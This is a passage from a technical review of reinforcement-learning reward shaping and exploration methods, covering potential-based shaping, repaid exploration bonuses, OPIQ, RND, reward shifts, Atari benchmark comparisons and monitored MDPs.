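The bonus removes the exponentially long wait to first reach the goal. With the learned reward, the agent then doesn't have to walk the chain repeatedly while the goal's value spreads back one cell at a time.

Devidze and colleagues also tested full versions of the method on a chain, a set of four rooms, and a task in which the agent must pick the right key before going to the goal. ExploRS outperformed the alternatives in all three. In some versions of the tasks, they added a distracting reward of 0.01, compared with 1 at the goal. On the key task with distractions, three methods that learned a reward but had no bonus did worse than the task reward alone. Their learned rewards encouraged the agent to pursue the first reward it found, much as the agent in the returning corridor learned to prefer the small reward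 near the start.

ExploRS requires little knowledge from the designer, but it has no invariance guarantee. The bonus fades, but the learned reward stays and need not come from a potential, so the agent's safety depends on how well ExploRS has tuned that reward. Devidze and colleagues tested the method only in small environments. They leave it to future work to test harder ones and to prove how fast and how reliably the full method learns.

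## Experiments with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and is usually meant to help the agent find that policy sooner. In experiments, the same potential can greatly speed up learning or prevent it altogether, depending on numbers unrelated to how good a hint the potential gives.

### One hint, several starting tables

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential, the true optimal value $V^*$ of every state. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, with a reward only at the goal. They varied only the initial value of every Q-table entry. With 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become consistent, because untried actions were tied with the best one in cells off its usual path. An initial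 value just below zero broke those ties. With 1 or −1, the agent still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

The reason lies in the first update to each entry. Every entry still equals $Q_{\text{init}}$, so Q-learning moves the entry towards $r+F+\gamma Q_{\text{init}}$. The entry rises only if

$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

A mostly greedy agent repeats an action whose estimated value has risen and drops one whose estimated value has fallen. Shaping therefore works only if it raises the estimates for steps towards the goal and lowers them for steps away from it.

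Suppose $\gamma=0.95$ and the table starts at −1, so the threshold is −0.05. Near the start of the grid, $V^*$ is below 0.1, and a step in the wrong direction has a shaped reward no worse than −0.01. This is above the threshold, so the step's entry in the table rises and the agent repeats the mistake. If the table starts at 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even the best step, with a shaped reward of 0, is below it. Every action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to work through all of them many times.

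Müller and Kudenko's repair is to add a constant to the potential:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma-1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{step}}$$

Here $r_{\text{step}}$ is the task reward for an ordinary step. The constant adds $b$ to the reward of every step except the last, because the potential at the end of an attempt has to stay at zero. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the learner behaves as if its table had started at $\Phi(s)+r_{\text{step}}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the hint plus the return from never finishing, whatever its actual initial values.

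They tested the formula on a grid with a distance-based potential, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and a limit of 250 steps per attempt. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the shift given by the formula (−0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on the starting value). With $\gamma=0.95$, a shift of 0.05 changes the values in the effective starting table by 1, which is as large as the goal reward.

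With a reward of −1 per step, the formula's shift (about 1) was again the only one that led to the best route, but some of the five runs learned very quickly and others not at all. The values in the effective starting table are close to −20 here, the return from receiving −1 per step forever. When an attempt runs out of time, the penalties stop, so the cell where it ended gets a far higher value than anything else in the agent's table, and some agents kept going back to that cell.

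The other two tests used neural networks. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and receives a reward of 1 per step until it fails or reaches 500 steps. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. With a shift of zero or less, the agent reliably learned faster and found a better policy than without shaping, but with a positive shift it failed almost immediately.

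The zero potential at the end of each episode probably explains this. If $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 100, so dropping the pole earns about 100 at once, while balancing earns about 2 per step. Balancing forever has a discounted return of about 200, so it's still the best policy, as the theorem requires. But an untrained agent drops the pole and collects the 100 long before it learns to balance.

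In MountainCar, where the reward was −1 per step and episodes were limited to 200 steps, the potential was the car's speed. This is an imperfect hint, since the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, produced the best ones. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' advice to shift rewards downwards for an agent that has to explore, because a shift of 1 removes the optimism created by the step penalty. Perhaps the agent didn't need that optimism because the speed hint already led it to rock back and forth.

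### Progress in small steps

A constant can't repair every potential. If a step raises a positive potential by $\delta$, the shaping reward is $\gamma(\Phi+\delta)-\Phi$, which is positive only if

$$\delta > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps of the shortest route across the 25-by-25 grid, and $\gamma=0.95$, the agent gets a positive shaping reward for each of the first 19 steps, nothing for the twentieth, and a negative reward for every correct step after that. Shifting the whole potential below zero creates the opposite fault, rewarding small steps away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko, extending an earlier analysis by Grzes and Kudenko, conclude that no continuous potential can avoid both faults for arbitrarily small steps.

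Using $B^{\Phi(s)}$ as the potential, with a base $B$ above 1, makes the threshold the same everywhere. If the constant is also right, a step earns a positive reward whenever $\delta$, the increase in $\Phi$, exceeds $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln B$. With $B=32$, the base used in the experiments, and $\gamma=0.95$, this threshold is 0.015, which is less than the 0.021 that each step across the grid adds to $\Phi$. A designer who wants faster learning therefore has to know the step reward, the learner's initial values and the smallest step that counts as progress, none of which appear in the invariance theorem.

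### Turning advice into a potential

Many hints are easier to write as rewards than as potentials. "Plus 1 for moving right or down" is one line, and it is sensible advice on a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any such advice into a potential over states and actions. The program learns the potential during training, as if it were the Q-value in a second task whose reward is minus the advice:

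$$\Phi(s,a) \approx -\text{advice}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging this gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)\approx\text{advice}(s,a)$. So once the potential has settled, the shaping reward on average equals the advice, which is the bonus that the conversion was supposed to make safe.

This method left out the correction for potentials over actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed the agent had to add back only the potential's initial value, which was zero. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, showed that it has to add back the current value. The initial value is correct only for the first state and action the agent visits.

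The original experiments used only good advice, which sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a four-cell grid, with a reward of 1 for each recommended move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the best policy, even when they initially chose random actions half the time. Agents using the method with the missing term restored converged to the best policy.

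But with the corrected method, agents given good advice on the same grid learned more slowly than agents given none. Positive advice drives the potential further and further below zero, so the value that the agent adds back is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. This makes the advised actions look worse than they should.

Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and the potential from the advice, and keeps them separate. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the largest

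$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where the minus sign undoes the one in the definition of $\Phi$. The weight $\xi$ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over a chosen number of attempts, after which the advice has no direct influence on what the agent does. On the four-cell grid, PIES found the best policy despite bad advice and learned somewhat faster with good advice. The gain from good advice was clearer on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole.

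The number of attempts over which the advice fades matters a lot. Behboudian and colleagues chose the best value for each case, which was 5 attempts for the bad advice on the small grid and 50 for the good. Outside an experiment, a designer doesn't know in advance whether their advice is good or bad, and policy invariance was attractive mainly because they didn't have to know.

### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

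An exploration bonus is also easy to write as a reward, but the agent may come to prefer wandering to finishing. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect such a bonus $F_t$ and take it back $D$ steps later:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{F_{t-D}}{\gamma^{D}}$$

Dividing by $\gamma^D$ makes the later deduction exactly cancel the discounted value of the bonus. Any bonus not yet deducted is subtracted on the last step. The general scheme is called generalized reward matching (GRM), and the special case in which all bonuses are deducted at the end is called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Both provably preserve the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. Each version can also be centred by first subtracting the average bonus, so that ordinary steps don't all look attractive.

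They argue that it is useful to wait some time before cancelling the bonuses. If the bonuses are cancelled immediately, the agent soon learns that they have no net value and stops following them. If they are cancelled very late, the agent may take too long to learn this.

The experiments used DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, with a reward only at the end. The bonus was $\alpha$ for the first visit to a state within an attempt, $\alpha/2$ for the second, and so on. Training lasted 10 million steps, and each entry in the table appears to come from a single training run.

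| Bonus | Steps to learn, $\alpha=0.005$, $\gamma=0.99$ | Length of route | Steps to learn, $\alpha=0.025$, $\gamma=0.995$ | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never | – |
| Not repaid | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never | – |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
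| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 8.71 million | 36.9 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

In the setting with the larger bonus, the agent needed some bonus to learn at all, but it delayed reaching the goal when the bonus was not subtracted again later. Waiting one step just before the goal reduces the agent's return from the task by 0.005 but adds a bonus of $0.025/(n+1)$ in a cell it has visited $n$ times, so waiting is worthwhile as long as $n$ is 3 or less. In the setting with the smaller bonus, waiting reduces the return by 0.01 and adds at most 0.0025, which is why the bonus did little harm there.

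Taking back the bonus after 10 steps stopped the agent from dawdling and made it learn fastest. The other versions were erratic. Taking back the bonus after one step without centring gave the shortest routes with the larger bonus, but the agent never learned the task when $\alpha$ was 0.02 instead of 0.025.

The ranking also changed with the task. In a second experiment, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. This is easy enough to learn without a bonus, and the plain Q-learner found the best route in about 500 attempts. With an unrepaid novelty bonus, the agent needed about 4,000 attempts to earn similar returns. Centred repayment largely kept the bonus from distracting the agent. But with repayment after 10 steps without centring, the fastest version in DoorKey, the agents ended up taking unnecessarily long routes.

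Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2025, with attempts of up to 4,500 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start of an attempt that long takes a penalty of about $4\times10^{19}$ at the end. Over DoorKey's maximum of 640 steps, with $\gamma=0.995$, the penalty is only 25. The agents with PBIM learned to stand still and never scored a point. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but its agents still performed significantly worse than those with an unconverted bonus.

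Forbes and colleagues also applied PIES to the bonus, fading it to zero by the middle of training. These agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. The early success may have had little to do with invariance. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the standard bonus was too large for this game, and that PIES brought it through better sizes while reducing it to zero.

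Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) changes a bonus only when it would reverse how an action compares with the agent's current policy on task reward. Suppose the current policy is worth 0.50 in task reward and 0.20 in bonuses, while another action is worth 0.45 and 0.35. The action is worse for the task but better in total, by 0.80 to 0.70, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.10. If an action is at least as good for the task but worse in total, ADOPS raises its bonus until the totals match. Because ADOPS leaves all other bonuses unchanged, the agent can keep collecting more bonus for some actions than for others, which a potential that depends only on states does not allow.

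Value estimates are poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES introduces the corrections gradually. Over 20 runs per method, ADOPES scored significantly higher than the unconverted bonus ($p=0.038$). Plain ADOPS also scored higher than the unconverted bonus, though no significant difference was reported. Both beat PIES by a wide statistical margin. These results come from one game and are only modest evidence.

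### Preserving only the destination

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) argue in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* that many robots don't need strict invariance. For example, someone who wants a robot to push a box to a mark may not care whether it takes the best route. The paper's relaxed shaping guarantees only that an agent optimal for the shaped reward ends up, and stays, where an agent optimal for the task reward would.

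The rule is simple. The agent receives 1 on every step it spends in the goal region and at most $\Delta$ on any step elsewhere, with $\Delta$ below 1. Waiting forever outside the goal is then worth at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, while an agent that needs $t_0$ steps to reach the goal can earn at least $\gamma^{t_0-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Going to the goal is better if

$$\gamma > \Delta^{1/(t_0-1)}$$

With $\Delta=0.5$ and a goal 50 steps away, $\gamma$ has to be above 0.986. The robot experiments used $\gamma=0.9$, which in this worst case is high enough only for goals up to about seven steps away. The condition is much weaker if the reward rises steadily along the route, and it disappears if the agent can increase its reward with every step.

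The guarantee also requires that the agent keep receiving reward after it reaches the goal. If reaching the goal ended the episode with a single reward of 1, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would get a higher return, 5, by staying just outside the goal and collecting 0.5 per step forever.

In exchange, a hint can influence the value of the steps that lead up to it. Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to walk to a flag and grab it, but has so far only walked there. With $\gamma=0.7$ and a potential of 0.5 at the flag, arriving gives a reward of 0.35 and each further step there gives −0.15. If the agent stays at the flag, the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly zero, so its value estimates don't favour walking there. An ordinary reward of 0.5 for every step at the flag would raise the estimated value of walking there.

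In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to push a box across a table, and 10% of its movements were random. A person had prepared a rough plan, which the robot couldn't follow exactly. The researchers turned the same plan into a relaxed reward and into a potential, and trained 40 agents with each. Some agents with the relaxed reward succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts. No agent with the potential or without shaping did so after 1,500 attempts. On an easier pushing task, most agents with the relaxed reward succeeded, but only one in 40 with the potential did.

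The researchers had searched for a good potential, including its scale, so this was a serious comparison. But Müller and Kudenko's inequality suggests that the setting was hard for potential-based shaping. With $\gamma=0.9$, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than 11%, whatever the potential's scale. Few steps near the end of the plan could have done so. A higher discount factor or an exponential potential might have narrowed the gap.

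### Subgoals for web agents

In 2026, researchers applied looser versions of potential-based shaping to language models. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) trained a model to do tasks on websites, such as finding the address for copying a software project. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and an attempt can take many clicks.

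Their method, MiRA, splits each task into subgoals and trains a second network to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The training labels come from successful attempts. If an attempt meets the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, and ends at step 9, its labels rise from 0 to 0.33, then to 0.67, and then evenly to 1. The shaped reward is

$$r' = r + \alpha\big[P(s') - P(s)\big]$$

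where $P$ is the predicted progress and $\alpha$ the size of the hint.

Wang and colleagues keep the difference of potentials. They also train a separate estimate of the chance of final success, using only real outcomes. They drop the discount factor inside the shaping reward, the zero potential at the end of an episode, and the requirements for a potential that changes during training. They say they follow a practical version of potential-based shaping rather than the classical one.

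These omissions should do limited damage. If the progress estimates stayed fixed and there were no discounting, the shaping rewards over an attempt would sum to $\alpha$ times the change in predicted progress, which is at most $\alpha$. A failed attempt can still earn some reward for the subgoals it met, but a successful attempt that makes as much progress earns 1 more.

The subgoals are only a rough guide. Among the attempts that Wang and colleagues examined, 21% of those that met every subgoal still failed, and 40% of the successful ones skipped at least one. Requiring every subgoal would have ruled out many valid routes. The subgoals worked better as a measure of progress, since the chance of success rose with each additional one met.

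The open model Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) succeeded 43.0% of the time on 165 test tasks after training with MiRA. It reached 30.9% after imitating demonstrations and 35.1% after training with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method. These figures compare complete training methods, so the shaping reward may not account for the whole difference. On map tasks, MiRA and WebRL both reached 30.8%, while another method, DigiRL, reached 34.6%.

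### Step-by-step rewards for proofs

Theorem proving offers a more reliable source of hints. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs, which consist of commands called tactics. It reports whether the whole proof is valid and, if not, which tactics contain errors. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used both kinds of report to train language models that write entire proofs in one go.

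If a proof succeeds, every tactic in it scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The program subtracts the model's average success rate on that problem from each score and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which determines the kind of step. It adds this tactic-level signal to the usual signal for the success of the whole proof.

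Kim and Yun use potential-based shaping mainly to interpret their scores. They describe them as a coarse approximation to shaping with a potential equal to the chance that the proof so far can still be completed, and zero after an error. But the scores are fixed numbers, not differences between potentials, and the method doesn't add them up over the proof, so nothing telescopes and the theorem doesn't apply. They had tried adding up the rewards, but found that it made training unstable.

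The average length of the proofs stayed stable, even though rewarding every tactic in a successful proof could encourage padding. The table shows the share of problems that the model STP-Lean solved within 64 tries on two standard test collections.

| Training signal | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
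| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Rewarding both tactics and whole proofs gained 1.3 points on MiniF2F over rewarding whole proofs alone, but nothing on ProofNet. With 32 tries, it gained 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. It added negligible computation because Lean had to check the proofs anyway. Compared with no further training, rewarding tactics alone raised the share of ProofNet problems solved from 17.2% to 18.3% with 32 tries, but lowered it with 64.

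## Experiments with optimistic rewards

When values are stored in a table, optimism needs only high starting values and a count of visits. With neural networks, the starting values become unreliable because training on visited states also changes the estimates for unvisited ones, and the counts become unreliable because camera images may never recur exactly.

Rashid and colleagues demonstrated these shifts in 2020 with ten small networks that they set to output about 3 for every input. After they trained the networks on a few data points, the outputs for other inputs had moved away from 3, by amounts that varied widely between networks. Initial optimism can therefore disappear before the agent has used it.

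### Substitutes for counting

In their 2021 survey, Amin and colleagues distinguished bonuses based on counts or prediction errors from optimism implicit in the starting values.

Pseudo-counts, which date from 2016, estimate a count from a density model, a program that gives each image a probability according to how much it resembles the images so far. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of a state and $\rho'(s)$ its probability after the model has trained on that state once more. If the model simply counted, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the total number of visits to all states. Solving the two equations for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

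$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,\big(1-\rho'(s)\big)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

The agent receives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{\hat N(s)}$, where $\hat N(s)$ is the pseudo-count. With $\beta=1$, if one more round of training triples a frame's probability from 0.001 to 0.003, the pseudo-count is only about 0.5 and the bonus is 1.4. For a familiar frame whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.0505, the pseudo-count is about 95 and the bonus is 0.10.

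Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, does without a density model. It passes each state through a network $f$ whose weights are random and never change, so that the output is a list of meaningless but fixed numbers. A second network $\hat f$ learns to predict these numbers for the states the agent visits, and the bonus is its error:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \big\lVert \hat f(s;\theta) - f(s)\big\rVert^2$$

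The error is small for states that resemble the training data and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. Other methods reward errors in predicting what happens next, which can make an agent keep seeking out noise.

The designer still has to decide how alike two states must be to count as the same. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Rashid and colleagues shrank each frame to 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of grey and counted the reduced frames. If the reduction is too coarse, new situations share a count with old ones and earn little bonus. If it is too fine, the agent stays optimistic about situations whose value its network could already estimate from similar ones.

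### Optimism when acting and when updating

Most deep reinforcement learning agents that use an exploration bonus add it to the reward, so they receive it only after trying an action. In Rashid and colleagues' two-action example, no bonus helps, however large, because it raises only the estimated value of the action the greedy agent happens to try first.

Their own algorithm, OPIQ, adds optimism to the value estimate instead:

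$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{\big(N(s,a)+1\big)^M}$$

With $C=1$ and $M=2$, an untried action gets an extra 1, which falls to 0.25 after one visit and 0.11 after two. The count is separate from the network, so training can't erase this optimism. (The 2022 method of Lobel and colleagues follows the same principle but measures the distance to the nearest experience.)

OPIQ uses $Q^+$ in two places. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q^+$, which draws it to actions it has never tried in its present state. When it updates the value of the step it has just taken, it moves the network's estimate towards

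$$r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^+(s',a')$$

This makes states with untried actions look valuable from further away, which encourages the agent to return to them. The constant $C$ can take different values for acting and updating.

The middle term is an ordinary bonus, which OPIQ still needs when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 half the time and another always gives 0.05. Without the bonus, and with $C=1$ and $M=2$, the first action's $Q^+$ falls to 0.04 if its first four tries fail, and the agent never tries it again. This happens in at least one run in 16. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with the bonus and $M \geq 1$, the table version has regret of the same order as optimistic Q-learning, even though its table starts at zero.

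One experiment tested OPIQ on a chain of 100 states, with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. Each attempt lasted 109 steps, so the agent could make very few mistakes and still reach the far end. The action that led forward was also shuffled in each state. Over 20 runs, OPIQ clearly outperformed the other methods. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) with a pseudo-count bonus didn't reliably find the far end. Raising the network's initial output to 1 helped considerably. Subtracting a constant from every reward failed completely, whether the constant was 0.1, 1 or 10, and those agents collected only the 0.001 reward.

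The next test was a maze shown to the agent as an image, with a reward only at the goal. Over eight runs, OPIQ found the goal and none of the other methods did. RND explored slowly because the image hardly changes when the agent moves by one cell, so the predictor network soon learns to predict the output for every image.

A version of OPIQ that was optimistic only when acting also found the goal. It differed from the DQN with pseudo-counts only in how it chose actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of acting optimistically. The best settings for the maze also suggest that acting optimistically matters, since $C$ was 100 for acting but only 0.01 for updating. Optimistic updates did make the results more stable, though.

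In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms within 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual training time, and scored significantly higher than the other methods. But each method had only four runs, and Rashid and colleagues tuned the settings for each task. The best $C$ for acting was 0.1 in this game, a thousandth of its value in the maze. OPIQ doesn't require a person to describe progress, but someone has to choose how to count visits and how large the optimism should be.

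### Shifting every reward

In 2022, Sun and colleagues got much better results from the method that had failed on the chain. They subtracted a constant from every reward, which is equivalent to optimistic initialisation if the learner's value estimates start near zero. In a small maze with a reward of 1 at the far corner, a Q-learner with this negative shift learned faster than one with a count-based bonus. They also tested mazes of different sizes, with eight runs for each. The shift made no difference up to size 10 but helped at sizes 15 and 20, where random moves were no longer enough.

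The random network distillation (RND) bonus starts near 1 for every state, so at first it acts like a positive reward shift and makes the starting values pessimistic. Sun and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant to keep the bonus at or below zero, which made it more negative for familiar states than for unfamiliar ones.

The experiments compared five versions of DQN on MountainCar and four navigation tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with ten runs of each.

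| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain DQN | The baseline |
| RND with its usual positive bonus | Worse than plain DQN in every task |
| No RND, 0.5 subtracted | Better than plain DQN |
| RND, 1.0 subtracted | Better than plain DQN |
| RND, 1.5 subtracted | Better than RND with 1.0 subtracted |

Pessimism may not fully explain why ordinary RND performed poorly. In these tasks the episode ends at the goal, so an agent that keeps receiving positive bonuses also has a reason not to finish. Subtracting a constant removes both problems.

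The shift also helped in some harder tasks. A simulated running robot that earned reward only for fast movement learned faster with a shift of −0.5. In two tasks with a robot arm, Sun and colleagues changed the usual rewards of −1 for failure and 0 for success to 0 and 1, which slowed learning drastically. This result reproduced, with a neural network, the difference Koenig and Simmons had found between penalising actions and rewarding goals.

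#### Does the shift leave the best policy alone?

As the pit example showed, Sun and colleagues' claim that a constant shift $b$ never changes the optimal policy fails when the agent's actions can end the attempt. The claim does hold if every attempt lasts for the same number of steps. With $n$ steps left, the shift adds

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

to every action, so the ranking doesn't change.

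Most of these experiments could not have shown whether subtracting a constant from the reward encourages agents to fail early. In the mazes, MountainCar and the MiniGrid tasks, the agent can end an attempt early only by reaching the goal, so a penalty for each step encourages it to reach the goal. In Humanoid, where the agent controls a simulated walking robot, an attempt normally ends when the robot falls. Good agents earn about 5 per step, so subtracting 5 removes most of the reward for staying upright. Even so, the shift raised final performance by 60% over eight runs. A shift that could in principle reward failure doesn't always do so in practice, but the designer has to check this for each task.

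#### Why it worked here and not on the chain

Sun and colleagues assume that the network's estimates for unfamiliar states stay near zero while those for familiar states fall, and they call this assumption mild. It appears not to have held for Rashid and colleagues' networks. On the chain, the inputs for two neighbouring states differed in just one number out of 100, so lowering the estimate for one state would also tend to lower it for the next. Exploration was also easier for Sun and colleagues' DQN agents, which worked in small grids and began with 90% random actions, reducing this gradually over the first fifth of training. The agents on the chain chose a random action only 1% of the time and had to make 99 correct moves. The two sets of results are compatible if the shift helps an agent that already has a fair chance of reaching new states, but can't guide it through a long unfamiliar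 stretch.

The size of the shift is also hard to choose. In the RND tests, subtracting between 1 and 2.5 worked well, while much larger shifts kept the agent exploring for too long. The same paper used positive shifts for agents that learn from recordings and can't explore, where useful values ranged from 1 to 50. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory for choosing the constant.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, automated the choice of reward shift. Their agent adjusted the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search program that keeps and recombines its best attempts, while the algorithm reconstructed a hidden string of bits. The reward at each step was the improvement minus the number of candidate solutions tested. The agent found good policies for short strings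 but not for long ones, and often forgot them later in training. The researchers attributed both problems to too little exploration, which $\epsilon$-greedy didn't fix. When a rule set the shift automatically, the learned policies consistently beat a well-known policy derived from theory at every length tested. This removes some manual tuning, but the evidence comes from a single artificial problem with a known solution.

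### Sixty video games

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the main test for exploration bonuses after an agent with pseudo-counts scored 6,600 points in 2016. By 2019, the best score was about 400,000. The agents differed in learning algorithm, training time and the amount of randomness in the controls, so better exploration might explain little of the improvement.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed these differences in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained each version for 200 million frames on 60 Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents with RND or either of two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above plain $\epsilon$-greedy. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts.

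In six other games with a reputation for sparse rewards and difficult exploration, no bonus gave a visible advantage, and in *Gravitar* $\epsilon$-greedy was significantly better than the other methods. Scores after 50 million frames show how much the effect of the bonuses depended on the game.

| Game | $\epsilon$-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS model) | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
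| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| *Venture* | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 |

At that point, RND had a higher average score than $\epsilon$-greedy in 33 of the 60 games, a lower score in 26 and the same score in one. The pseudo-counts in the table scored higher than $\epsilon$-greedy in 19 games and lower in 41. Many of these differences are small, and they don't suggest a general benefit from either method.

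Tuning might have caused the poor results, since researchers usually choose the size of a bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then apply it to other games, which could favour too much exploration. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games. Scores on those five rose, but the bonuses still gave little advantage elsewhere. Training for five times as long didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Scores fell in some games, perhaps because the bonus had almost vanished by then, leaving the agent little incentive to explore.

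Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms had made the bonuses redundant. Researchers had classified the six games as hard because an early DQN failed on them, but Rainbow could learn some of them with only $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. Rainbow stores its experience and replays surprising steps more often, so it can learn from a rare success without visiting the same place many times. Across the 60 games, the most consistent improvement came from a method that uses no bonus and instead adds adjustable noise to the network's weights.

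This comparison did not include OPIQ, so the results don't rule out a benefit from optimism in choosing actions. But standard bonuses have continued to give mixed results. A standard bonus was hard to improve on in Forbes and colleagues' 2025 tests in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while three standard bonuses did worse than no bonus on a robot task in the 2026 SLOPE experiments.

### When the agent can't see its reward

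An optimistic agent corrects its overestimates by trying actions that look good and lowering its estimates when it sees disappointing rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studied tasks in which the agent cannot always see the reward. For example, a robot might learn how well it did only when a sensor is on or when it asks a human expert, and either may carry a penalty.

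The example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It always receives the value of a coin it collects, but it can see that value only if it has pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. Once the agent knows what the coins are worth, the best policy is to ignore the button and collect the large coin.

An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It takes the left one because that coin is nearer and pushing the button carries a penalty. It can't see the reward, so its estimate doesn't fall and it takes the left coin on every later attempt. R-max has the same problem. Pushing the button looks worse than going straight for a coin in every model the agent considers plausible, yet it is the only way to find out which model is right.

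This is a different problem from sparse reward. Even if every step also had a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent would still take the small coin, because that would end the penalties sooner.

Parisi and colleagues call such a task a monitored MDP. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent receives a number for the reward or a symbol that means "unobservable", and the agent's actions can change the monitor's state. The agent has to maximise the real rewards, including those it can't see, minus any penalties for monitoring.

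Their alternative keeps exploration apart from estimates of reward. At each time $t$, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\ln t}{N_{\min}}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the number of times it has tried that pair. If $\beta_t$ is above a chosen threshold, the agent heads for the pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, it needs about 7 visits to every pair by step 1,000 but only 14 by step one million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

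The agent learns a separate set of values for reaching each pair, using an imaginary reward of 1 when it reaches that pair and 0 otherwise. It can always see whether it has reached the pair, so these values improve even when the monitor hides the real reward. In the corridor, the agent tries pushing the button as it would any other pair, despite the penalty.

The experiments used small tasks with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1, with 100 runs per method. When outcomes were deterministic and rewards were always visible, optimistic initialisation was the best choice, as theory predicts. But optimistic agents settled on poor policies even when the monitor only hid half the nonzero rewards at random and did not penalise the agent. They had to guess the hidden rewards, and wrong guesses kept them from exploring further.

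With other monitors, the agent had to take a penalty of 0.2, find the right expert, or perform a sequence of penalized actions to see a reward. Parisi and colleagues' method was the only one that learned the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every task and monitor. The agents with count-based bonuses and $\epsilon$-greedy exploration failed in most runs, especially with the harder monitors.

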